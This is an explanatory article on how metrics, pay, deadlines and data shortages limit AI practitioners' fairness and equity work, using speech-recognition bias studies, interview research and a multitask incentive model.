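# How organisational incentives and short-term pressures limit AI practitioners' work on equity

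## Equity work in AI teams and how researchers study it

Equity work in artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to keep a system's benefits and harms from falling unjustly on some groups of people. Practitioners inside companies do much of this work. They are the engineers, data scientists, annotators, designers and product managers whose jobs shape a system. Some hold dedicated equity posts, while others fit the work around their existing jobs. Researchers began systematically asking practitioners about equity work around 2019, and many of the answers have been more about their employers than about the mathematics, such as release dates that leave no time for checks and decisions that other people make.

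Companies usually group work on equity and fairness under "responsible AI", a term that also covers transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Equity and fairness do not mean the same thing.

### Fairness and equity

Fairness is a narrower idea than equity, and usually a measurable one. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) gave a deliberately broad definition to interviewees who wanted one: a fairness problem exists wherever a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may find undesirable. In a fairness check, a team looks for such problems by measuring the system's performance separately for each group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation, and then decides what to do about any differences.

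Whether a system counts as fair can depend on the measure chosen. Under demographic parity, a lender's system must approve the same share of applicants in every group. Under equalized odds, its rate of wrongful approvals must be the same in every group, and so must its rate of wrongful refusals. Suppose that 60% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30% in another. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalized odds because it would make no mistakes, but it would fail demographic parity because its approval rates would differ by 30 percentage points.

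*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes equality, where each group receives the same resources or outcomes, from equity, where each receives what it needs to succeed. Equity includes correcting disadvantages that existed before the system did. However, many papers don't define the term. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) read 202 papers on equity and technology and found that only 27% defined equity. Those definitions fell into three groups, based on whether resources should be distributed according to need, according to contribution, or equally.

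Speech recognition shows the difference between the two goals. A recogniser turns speech into text, and engineers score it by its word error rate, the number of words it substitutes, deletes or inserts divided by the number the speaker said. African American English is a rule-governed variety of English. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) attributes recognisers' poor performance on it partly to standardised training data that miss its sounds, vocabulary and style. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported average error rates of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap, 20% against 15%, in four commercial systems tested in 2022, though with only four speakers from each ethnic group,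 all reading word lists.

Newer technology has lowered the error rates without closing the gap. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on recordings of people reading the same sentences, and Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate system for Black speakers still got 8.5% of their words wrong, against 2.8% for white speakers. The oldest design had the smallest relative gap between groups, but it did badly for everyone, with an error rate of about 42% for Black speakers. A team that compared recognisers only by the ratio between groups' error rates would therefore choose the worst one. For this reason, Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the ratio and each group's own error rate.

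A fairness check on speech recognition could stop at error rates, but someone concerned with equity would also ask how the errors have already harmed people and who should benefit from fixing them. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures left African American users feeling "othered". According to Howard University, many Black users have changed the way they speak to make voice products understand them, so recordings of ordinary use contain little natural African American English, and collecting more of them would not help much. Howard and Google Research instead gathered 600 hours of speech from 32 states at community events and in the weeks that followed. The university owns the data and offered them first to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, while Google may use them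 to improve its own products.

### Where equity can enter the making of a product

An AI product goes through roughly six steps: choosing a problem, preparing data, training, testing, launching and monitoring. Teams loop back to earlier steps, and job titles vary between companies, but people working on later steps tend to take earlier decisions as given.

When a company builds a voice assistant, for example, executives and a product manager, who sets the product's priorities and schedule and answers for its launch, decide what the assistant is for and whom it has to understand. If they count speakers of African American English among its core users, recognising that speech becomes part of the specification; otherwise, somebody will have to argue for it later. Teams often used to leave fairness out at this stage. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and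 colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, reports that research from 2024 and 2025 describes many teams considering affected groups while they are still formulating the problem.

Next the team needs recordings and transcripts. Data managers and engineers decide what to collect or buy, and annotators, who often work for outside vendors, label it. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection, and 58% of those said they considered fairness when using that control. Collecting data with fairness in mind can cost money. An engineer working on automated essay scoring told the researchers that scoring African American students fairly would require examples of high-scoring essays by African American students. The company had very few, and getting more meant identifying schools to collect essays from and paying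 people to score them. Annotators may also notice problems, but Deng and colleagues found that they have few ways to object to biased labelling instructions.

Engineers and data scientists train the model. They choose the type of model and the quantity it should minimise, usually an average of its errors, and they can give extra weight to speakers who are under-represented in the data. Many teams now build on a general-purpose model from another company. That company lacks data on the people who will eventually use the product, while the team building the product knows little about what went into the model.

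An overall error rate can hide differences between groups, because it weights each group's rate by its share of the words in the test. If speakers of African American English supply 5% of the words, cutting their error rate from 35% to 19% improves the overall figure by only 0.8 of a percentage point. Developers rarely choose tests that would expose such differences. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined technical reports on prominent recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations took any account of accent diversity. The study also tested 16 systems on eight data sets of regional and second-language accents, which are a separate issue from African American English. The gap between standard and minority accents narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight. From one generation of systems to the next, the error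 rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points. Metzger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Developers use standard benchmarks partly to check whether a new version has become worse at something, but these checks don't cover accents missing from the benchmarks.

A well-designed test set can reveal bias. One image-captioning team in the study by Holstein and colleagues discussed in advance which biases to look for, built its test set around them, and found that the system labelled female doctors as nurses. Other teams could not run a comparable check because they had no data on users' race or gender, or had it only as totals for a whole school or region.

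The product manager and, above them, executives usually decide whether to launch. Equity can be a condition of release at this point if somebody has the power to impose it. After launch, support staff and the teams that handle abuse and safety complaints see the failures first. An image classification engineer told Holstein and colleagues, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." About half of the survey's respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment. By then the team has already settled on its users, data and model. Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly consult end users at this late stage, to detect faults, and seldom early enough to influence the design.

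### What the evidence consists of

Nearly everything researchers know about equity work in AI teams comes from asking the people involved. The broadest collection of these results is an August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. The reviewers started from 45 studies they already knew, searched computer-science databases and several wider ones, and followed citations in both directions. They included peer-reviewed work that gathered evidence from practitioners in industry. They excluded papers that only built or tested a tool, and studies confined to public-sector developers, academics or crowdworkers. The resulting 161 studies date from 2019 to August 2025, with two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

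Interviews were the most common method. The reviewers counted 106 studies that used them, with 27 participants on average, 28 that used surveys and 26 that used workshops; some studies combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of what practitioners perceive than of what would change if their employer changed its rules.

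More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and the finding recurs from 2019 through 2025. This count measures how often the complaint comes up across different samples, but not what proportion of companies it describes.

Several features of the collection limit how widely its results apply. Researchers with US affiliations contributed to 45.3% of the studies, and those in the United Kingdom to another 16.7%. Most of the studies deal with older, predictive machine learning. Deng and colleagues note that there is still little research on practitioners who work on generative AI or at laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This gap is serious in 2026 because many other products depend on the models these laboratories build.

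"Responsible AI" is also an imperfect proxy for fairness. Four of the studies asked practitioners to rank the concerns it covers. Privacy came first in all four, while fairness ranked near the top in two and lower in the other two. A company could take responsible AI seriously by focusing on privacy and still do very little about error rates for Black speakers.

The reviewers are also close to their subject. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of the kind they were reviewing; three of them co-wrote the 2019 study with other colleagues. The finding on priority is hard to attribute to their affiliation, because people employed by a large technology company have little to gain from reporting that such companies neglect responsible AI. Their account of the industry's progress calls for somewhat more caution.

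Two interview studies examine the organisational side in detail. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, asking participants to recommend others. They included only people whose work directly affected machine-learning products and touched on responsible AI, and excluded anyone in a purely research role. Participants came from many professions, including law, policy, marketing, human resources, engineering and product management, but 21 of the 26 were in the United States. The interviewers came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, and had jobs much like those of the participants. They later presented early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed what might help an imaginary company with the same problems.

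Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) had more difficulty recruiting interviewees for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They approached more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and some on the advice of company lawyers. Most of the interviewees were current or former ethics workers, but four worked in machine learning with no particular focus on responsible AI, which gave the researchers a perspective from outside ethics work. The interviewees' companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, but this fieldwork did not include the meetings in which product teams make decisions.

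Both studies trace obstacles to the way companies organise and reward work, but both draw more on established organisations, so their findings may not hold in small firms. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) drew mostly on teams of four to twelve people and warns that its results may not hold in large enterprises with dedicated responsible AI teams.

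### From volunteers to formal roles

Such dedicated teams were uncommon when this research began. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267 people. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time and on their own initiative, and most said their organisations did not generally reward them for it. In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, while 21% said it did so a lot or a great deal. The interviewees were probably keener on fairness work than most practitioners, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias.

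The change was already under way in the sample that Rakova and colleagues gathered later that year. Eleven of their 26 interviewees volunteered time outside their official job, while 15 had official roles connected with responsible AI. Of those 15, eight had come from outside the organisation and seven had moved from other roles within it, most often in project management. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were being prepared for release.

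Studies published since 2023 describe a more settled profession. Deng and colleagues list posts for responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and report that many practitioners now have established procedures for fairness testing, whereas earlier practitioners improvised. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times. Some of the apparent change may come from how researchers recruit participants, because they can now look for job titles that barely existed in 2019. The best check on this is Vaast's 2025 study, which the review includes. Vaast went back in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, and these practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence of how much fairness work companies now pay for.

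The shift from volunteers to professionals also happened mainly in technology companies. US lenders have run fairness programmes for decades because the law forbids them to discriminate in granting credit. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone who worked at an institution under these laws described a designated unit responsible for compliance. The lenders always had a required procedure for testing their models and typically examined most closely the ones with the most direct effect on consumers, but the tests varied widely between firms.

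This seems inconsistent with a handful of older studies of regulated fields, including finance, hiring and healthcare, in the review by Deng and colleagues. Those studies found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely supplied the expertise or support to do it. Regulatory supervision may explain part of the difference. Examiners routinely inspect lenders for discrimination even when nobody has complained, whereas the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints.

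## How metrics, pay and promotion direct effort

When no examiner inspects a company's tests, fairness work competes for employees' time with whatever else the company rewards. Practitioners tell researchers that their managers mostly reward progress on a few metrics, which rarely include equity.

### From company goal to working week

A company usually starts with a broad aim, such as making the voice assistant that people use every day. Executives turn that aim into a North Star metric, the one number, such as monthly users or revenue, by which the company judges its success. Each team then gets its own metric, which should help improve the North Star metric, and a quarterly target. At review time, managers look at how much each person contributed to the target, and promotions depend on that contribution. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed described these metrics as central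 to their negotiations with product teams. One trust and safety worker said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way."

Suppose a voice assistant's speech team has to lower its overall word error rate this quarter. If speakers of African American English supply 5% of the test data, cutting their error rate by 16 percentage points lowers the overall rate by only 0.8 points, while cutting everyone else's by one point lowers it by 0.95. An engineer who has time for only one of these projects before the review will get more credit for the second, which does nothing for speakers of African American English.

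The North Star metric, monthly users, would not correct this. It counts everyone who uses the assistant, however badly the assistant understands them. Black users who change the way they speak in order to be understood are still counted, so the metric does not reflect the failure.

Senior staff can find the same metrics reassuring. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because "launches are reviewed, there are launch metrics." He said he had never noticed a fairness problem around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias. A former engineer at another firm told the researchers that people at the top had no incentive to help staff who had ethics experience make changes.

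Even teams that consider fairness often judge it by standard performance metrics. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, 11 of 26 participants reported using these metrics as a stand-in for fairness, while only three reported using explicit fairness metrics. By that standard, the speech engineer's 0.95-point gain would count as progress on fairness. Six participants treated fairness as negotiable, and five gave it at least as much priority as delivering features.

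### A model of divided effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists a standard way to analyse jobs in which an employer wants several things from the same worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Older theories of incentive pay could not account for the critics' worry because they dealt with a single task. When a job has several tasks, pay affects how people divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work.

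A simplified version of the model fits an AI practitioner. She puts effort t1 into the launch metric and effort t2 into equity. Her effort costs her

(t1² + t2² + 2γ·t1·t2) / 2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work is more tiring than the one before. γ (gamma), which ranges from −1 to 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. When γ is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, as happens when both have to fit into the same week.

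A practitioner gains b1 for each unit of launch work and b2 for each unit of equity work. Both rewards include pay, better promotion prospects and a manager's approval. b2 also reflects her own concern about equity, so it can be well above zero even if her employer offers nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it.

She will add effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the extra cost. For launch work that point comes when b1 = t1 + γ·t2, and for equity work when b2 = t2 + γ·t1. Solving the two equations together gives

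t1 = (b1 − γ·b2) / (1 − γ²)

t2 = (b2 − γ·b1) / (1 − γ²)

The launch reward, b1, has a minus sign in the formula for equity effort, so if γ is positive, raising b1 lowers the effort she puts into equity.

The table below shows the size of the effect for some invented numbers. The equity reward, b2, stays at 0.6 in every row.

| Launch reward (b1) | Launch effort if γ = 0.5 | Equity effort if γ = 0.5 | Equity effort if γ = −0.5 |
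|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.60 |

With γ at 0.5, raising the launch reward from 0.4 to 1.0 cuts equity effort from 0.53 to 0.13, and raising it to 1.2 cuts equity effort to zero. The practitioner still cares about equity just as much as before, but a manager who saw only her output might conclude that she had lost interest.

Equity effort reaches zero when the launch reward, b1, equals the equity reward, b2, divided by γ. If her equity reward were twice as large, at 1.2, she would keep doing some equity work until the launch reward reached 2.4. Hiring people who care more about equity therefore raises the launch reward at which they stop working on it, but a large enough launch reward will still make them stop.

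In the last column, γ is negative, so each kind of work makes the other easier. For example, recordings from a wider range of speakers might also fix errors that affect everyone. A bigger launch reward then increases equity effort, from 1.07 to 1.47 in the table. Much of the argument inside companies about whether fairness is good for business is in effect about whether γ is positive or negative.

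Holmstrom and Milgrom focused mainly on what the employer should do. If nobody can measure equity work, the employer can influence it only by changing the launch reward. Ignoring the risk that variable pay poses to employees, the best launch reward is B1 − γ·B2, where B1 and B2 are what a unit of launch work and a unit of equity work are worth to the employer. If each is worth 1 and γ is 0.5, the employer should set the launch reward at 0.5 instead of 1, which would raise equity effort from 0.13 to 0.47.

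Sometimes it is best not to reward the measurable task at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder working on someone's home, where the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder has to divide their attention between speed and care, a fixed fee is better than a bonus for speed.

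These conclusions depend on the employer valuing both tasks. If equity work is worth nothing to the employer, B2 is zero, the best launch reward is 1, and the employer would choose to have the practitioner neglect equity. Neglect can therefore result from a badly designed reward or from an employer that doesn't want the work, and staff who see only the reward will find it hard to tell which is the cause.

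### How practitioners' accounts compare with the model

The interviews include clear examples of employers strongly rewarding product launches. Rakova and colleagues found that employers most commonly judged the practitioners in their study on work that generated revenue. Those in product teams often had to express their responsible AI work as numbers of clicks, new users or departing customers, even when these measures did not fit the work.

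Employers often contributed almost nothing to the reward for equity work. Interviewees said that performance reviews did not count responsible AI work, and one reported that many volunteers "had trouble figuring out how to put this work" into their evaluations. Some volunteers risked their advancement by doing it. For these people, b2 must have been almost entirely personal concern. Most interviewees also had some difficulty explaining the effect of their work, which made it harder to get credit even from a sympathetic manager.

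Rakova and colleagues also heard about incentives that the two-task model leaves out. Some employers rewarded technically complex solutions whether or not the problem needed them. An engineer there would get little credit for arranging more recordings of under-represented speakers, even if the recordings reduced errors more than a new model design did. For researchers, one interviewee said, a question specific to one product may not be interesting enough to publish, and privacy can prevent them from publishing results based on customer data. A company researcher who wants recognition from other researchers may therefore avoid the fairness problems in the company's own products.

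Practitioners who asked for a change that might hurt the main metric could face a very high standard of proof. Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His team studied whether to slow down parts of the company's AI products to make them more responsible. To persuade the company, the team had to show that leaving the products alone would lose it more money than slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. Without that evidence, the company kept favouring engagement.

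His team was concerned with harm in general, but the same test would be especially hard to pass for equity. A product can fail a small group badly and cost the company very little, because the group accounts for little of its revenue. Some practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues made a more promising financial argument, that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. That argument is persuasive only if the company expects someone to notice the harm.

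Practitioners and product teams also disagreed about whether γ is positive. In the study by Ali and colleagues, some teams told ethics workers that fairness changes would "degrade" their models or cause the teams to miss revenue targets. The trust and safety worker often heard this concern but had not found that such changes made models worse. A team that believes the two goals conflict will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

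Another interviewee avoided the dispute by rarely using the words "fairness" or "ethics". She told product teams that she was there to help them "make a better product." In the model's terms, she was trying to convince them that γ is negative. Where she is right, she can get fairness work done without any change to the company's targets. But the approach works best when solving a problem also improves the main metric, and it is weaker for a small group of users, whose gains barely affect an average.

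Deng and colleagues found similar doubts in the wider literature, with practitioners in many studies thinking that appeals to profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. One 2024 study described companies that adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business. Direct demand from customers may be more effective. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. It is less clear whether customers would ask as readily for fairness towards other people.

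For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation, Malone-Gawu (2025) asked AI practitioners where bias comes from. Pressure from business goals was one of three main explanations. "The business incentive is to move fast," said one consultant, who added that ethical vetting came second to delivery. A systems architect had grown tired of raising fairness when "every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are key performance indicators). A data scientist said that people could see a bias and point it out but still had to deliver the product. These accounts are close to the model's central prediction that equity work falls while people's values stay the same. One participant, however, described ethics checks that had become a successful part of a team's routine.

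The dissertation is weak evidence on its own. It usually gives the number of interviewees as nine, but its table of participants lists ten and one passage mentions eleven. Six of the ten in the table are founders or consultants, who may never have the kind of performance review that employees describe. The consultant's remark about incentives may well come from observing clients. Malone-Gawu also recruited partly through professional networks and referrals, which tend to reach people who already care about the subject.

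None of these interview studies measured how people divided their working hours or compared the same team before and after its targets changed. Their findings are consistent with the direction of the effect the model predicts, but they can't show how large the effect is.

### What an equity metric would change

The obvious remedy is to reward equity work directly. The trust and safety worker was once advised that it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had adopted a North Star metric related to fairness. Interviewees in Rakova and colleagues' study also hoped that product teams' KPIs would one day include responsible AI. A few employers have since put parts of this work into performance targets.

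In the model, an accurate equity metric would work well. The practitioner with a launch reward of 1.0 puts only 0.13 into equity. If her employer raises her equity reward by 0.3, to 0.9, her equity effort returns to 0.53 and her launch effort falls from 0.93 to 0.73. The employer could get the same equity effort by cutting the launch reward to 0.4, but her launch effort would fall to 0.13. With an equity metric, practitioners would also no longer have to prove that each fairness problem costs money, because the company would already have accepted fairness as a goal.

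All of this assumes that the metric captures what the company wants. One participant in the study by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness toolkits, software that helps engineers see how a model performs for different groups. The engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer and no legal standard to consult.

The question was reasonable, because engineers have to plan their work and can usually judge from a number when they have met their other goals. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also wanted clearer standards, partly so that individual employees would not have to decide alone how much inequality is acceptable. But a threshold can distort effort. Suppose a speech team earns its bonus if no group's error rate is above 15%. If the highest group error rate is 16%, the team has a strong reason to make one more improvement. At 14%, it has no financial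 reason to continue. At 35%, it may decide that it can't reach the target this quarter and work on something else, although this is the case where users most need the improvement.

A metric based on the ratio between groups' error rates creates a different problem, because a team can improve it without helping anyone. If a speech recogniser gets 10% of Black speakers' words wrong and 5% of white speakers', the ratio is 2. The team could bring it down to 1.5 by reducing the error rate for Black speakers to 7.5%, or by letting the rate for white speakers rise to 6.7%. Targets that also counted each group's own error rate would prevent this, and would extend the advice Ginjala and colleagues give for reports.

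Other loopholes are harder to close because the team usually controls the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A speech team could do something less blatant, such as testing on carefully read sentences instead of conversation or leaving out the accents with the worst results. It could also choose the fairness measure that makes its system look best, since a system that fails demographic parity may still pass equalized odds. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Those practitioners may simply have been confused, but a bonus would give others a reason to do the same deliberately.

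Some interviewees told Rakova and colleagues that misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics. The model can help explain why. Here t1 stands for work that improves the fairness metric, and t2 for equity work that the metric misses, such as finding out how recognition failures affect people or deciding who should benefit from their recordings. If the two compete for time, a bigger reward for t1 reduces t2, as before. A narrow equity metric could therefore leave less time for work that some practitioners had been doing out of conviction.

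Small groups add a further difficulty because their results are noisy. If a speech recogniser's true error rate is 20%, the rate measured on 500 words will typically be off by about 1.8 percentage points by chance, assuming each word is independent. With 50,000 words, it will typically be off by about 0.18 points. Companies tend to have the fewest recordings of the people their products serve worst. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers should attach weaker rewards to noisier measures, since otherwise people's pay depends too much on luck. An employer following this advice would give the least weight to equity results for the smallest groups, unless it first paid for larger tests.

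Several ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that they were concentrating on defining measures of fairness because their companies rewarded only measurable goals. The researchers point out that these workers could have spent the time on practices that were likely to help.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can weaken the rewards for competing tasks or restrict those tasks by rule, for instance by forbidding a launch until a fairness check is complete. It can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks and the strong incentives to one employee and the remaining tasks to another. A separate fairness team on fixed salaries would be an example of this division.

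Fairness work is difficult to divide between specialists and product teams because their tasks depend on each other. Some product teams tried to hand all of it to the specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, even though the product teams had the expertise in the model. A specialist may not have to meet a launch metric, but she still needs several days' help from engineers who do.

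## Deadlines and the time, staff and data that fairness checks need

A fairness check takes more than engineers' time. Before measuring anything, a team has to decide which groups to compare and what to measure. It then needs test data from every group, labelled with each person's group and the correct answer, such as an accurate transcript of what a speaker said. Somebody has to analyse the results and judge whether a difference matters. If it does, the team needs more time to repair the system and test it again.

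A company can run short of time, staff or data for fairness checks, and one shortage often causes another. Teams often lack data on a group because they don't have the money or time to collect it. With a budget and a few weeks, they can usually collect some.

### How much data a comparison takes

Suppose a system makes mistakes in 10% of cases for some group. If a team tests it on n cases chosen at random from that group, the 95% margin of error is about

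1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / n)

If the true error rate is 10%, a test on 100 cases has a margin of error of ±5.9 percentage points, so the team could easily get a result of 5% or 15%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is ±1.9 points, so ten times as much data makes the result only about three times as precise.

Comparing two groups is harder because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for one group and 15% for another. The team needs about 680 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With only 100 from each, it would miss the difference about four times in five. It might then give its managers the true but misleading report that it had found no evidence of unfairness.

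Fairness checks need more data when groups are small. If a group makes up 5% of users, a team sampling at random needs about 20,000 cases to get 1,000 from that group. Checking combinations of characteristics takes even more data. Four ethnic groups, two genders and three age bands make 24 combinations, which would require 24,000 labelled cases at 1,000 each.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand recordings from 20 speakers contain less information than a thousand recordings from a thousand speakers, because a recogniser that mistranscribes someone once will probably do so again. To get a precise result, the team has to recruit more people, which usually takes longer than recording more sentences from the same ones.

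### How teams choose groups and find data

Few teams can check every group, so they have to choose which ones to check. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies make these choices. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops with the team to plan a fairness check of its own product. Seven of the ten teams completed the workshops. The study is several years old, and most of the teams worked on language products such as text prediction and summarisation. But the researchers watched people make these choices, whereas most studies of practitioners rely on what participants remember.

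The two workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning in between. None of the teams discussed the subject again until the second workshop, although some had other fairness work under way. The researchers don't establish whether the teams lacked time or interest. Either way, the teams had agreed to take part in a study of fairness, so others would probably have done no better.

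Choosing what to measure was easy for teams with a standard measure, such as word error rate for speech recognition. Most teams had no such measure and needed long discussions to choose one. One text-prediction team normally counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but a team member pointed out that people can use a feature without getting what they want. The team had begun to invent measures of quality, which adds work before any testing can start. A fraud-detection team let its customers, companies that ran money-transfer services, define the measure, and nobody had consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag.

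Every team then listed many more affected groups than a single check could cover. Some participants wanted to start with the groups that would be most seriously harmed, but many teams had no way to ask those groups about their experiences, so they had to guess. One participant suggested multiplying the severity of a harm by the share of users affected. Under that rule, a problem with a severity of 2 out of 10 that affects 60% of users scores 1.2, while one with a severity of 9 that affects 5% scores 0.45. The team would fix the milder problem first, even though each person in the smaller group suffers far more.

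Three of the seven teams considered starting with the problems that were easiest to fix. One participant gave the example of performance on British English, which the team could improve quickly. Speakers of British English probably don't get especially poor service, but a team with little time can complete that check and report a success. Teams also thought about bad publicity, which sometimes favoured a disadvantaged group. One participant, for example, rated the publicity risk of failing speakers of African American English as medium or high. But concern about publicity gives less protection to people who can't attract attention on social media.

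Commercial plans affected the choice too. Almost every team said its employer ranked countries and languages by business opportunity and released products in that order. One participant worried that people in the lowest tier might get a useful feature two years after everyone else, which would widen the gap between them. Releasing a product in stages can give a team time to check each market before moving on to the next, but participants said release dates followed the market strategy and did not seem to depend on fairness checks. One product manager said that because "the gas pedal is to the metal," they had to support every language and region at once.

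After choosing its groups, a team had to find data about them. Company privacy rules protected users by limiting the collection of personal information, but also left teams without the group labels they needed. Under their agreements with customers, some teams could not collect the data without rebuilding part of their systems. Another team had no budget for more testing or labelling.

Three teams discussed asking their own colleagues to provide data. This is quick and cheap, and colleagues can consent to the use of their information. But the data then comes from what one participant called "people who type like us, talk like us," so a system could pass a test that leaves out the users it serves worst. Participants thought many teams were solving the same problem separately, and wanted their companies to supply a common list of groups and a shared store of test data. Madaio and colleagues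 warn that a common list may not fit every product or country.

### The people who make the data

People also have to collect and label the data a company pays for. For *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in the United States who produce data sets for language technology, including researchers, engineers and annotators. They analysed 47 responses from late 2023 and held one focus group with five practitioners in March 2024. Twenty of the 47 respondents were Black, and the average age was 29. The survey team recruited partly through its own professional contacts and does not present the results as representative of the field.

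Of the 47 respondents, 36 (76.6%) said data teams' responsibility for building systems that accurately represent users was important or very important. Only 11 (23.4%) had experience mitigating bias in training data. The two percentages add up to 100 by coincidence, since they come from separate questions and the groups could overlap.

The survey doesn't show that employers prevented the rest from acting on their beliefs. Companies divide data work among specialists, and an annotator may never get a task that involves bias. Twenty-eight respondents said that seeking varied data either did not apply to their role or was not a major consideration. The researchers did not separate those two answers, which makes it harder to tell how many people could have done this work but didn't.

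The focus group gave more direct evidence of pressure. A language engineer who had spent about two years as an annotator said speed had mattered much more than quality because of deadlines. Participants also described companies that first looked for the cheapest way to produce the most data and considered diversity afterwards. The engineer added that short contracts did not meet workers' basic needs, which gives them little reason to spend time on a difficult problem such as bias.

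In the survey, however, 68% of respondents said that annotators' success depended on the quality of their annotations, and only 32% mentioned speed. The engineer's experience may have been unusual, or employers may value quality in general but give it up when a deadline approaches, which a question about standards of success would not detect. The researchers chose the five focus-group participants partly because their survey answers were compelling, so their accounts show how the pressure can work but not how common it is.

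One respondent had never involved members of affected communities because the data had usually "already" been collected when the respondent's work began. Other people had chosen which speakers to record, and changing that choice would have meant paying for a second collection.

### Why fairness teams hear about problems late

Product teams also often consult fairness specialists late. In a hypothetical example, a speech team works in 12-week cycles and launches at the end of week 12. The company's fairness team takes one week to test the model and finds a large performance gap between groups. Collecting more recordings takes three weeks, and retraining and retesting the model takes another. The work takes five weeks in total, so it must start by the end of week 7 to be finished by launch.

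| Product team consults the fairness team | Test results | New recordings | Repaired model | Effect on launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 3 | Week 4 | Week 7 | Week 8 | None, with 4 weeks to spare |
| End of week 7 | Week 8 | Week 11 | Week 12 | None, with no time to spare |
| End of week 10 | Week 11 | Week 14 | Week 15 | 3 weeks late |

If the product team waits until the end of week 10, the launch either slips by three weeks or goes ahead without the full repair. In the week left after the test, engineers may have time to retrain the model on existing data, giving more weight to under-represented speakers. This might help, but the model can't learn sounds and words that its data don't contain. Late consultation therefore pushes teams towards repairs that need no new data, whether or not those repairs would work.

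If the product team asks at the end of week 3, the fairness team finishes in week 8. That leaves four weeks, exactly enough to collect more recordings and retrain again if the first repair fails. If there is no new model to test that early, the fairness team could test the previous version or an early prototype. For a completely new product, it could at least check whether the planned data include enough people from each group.

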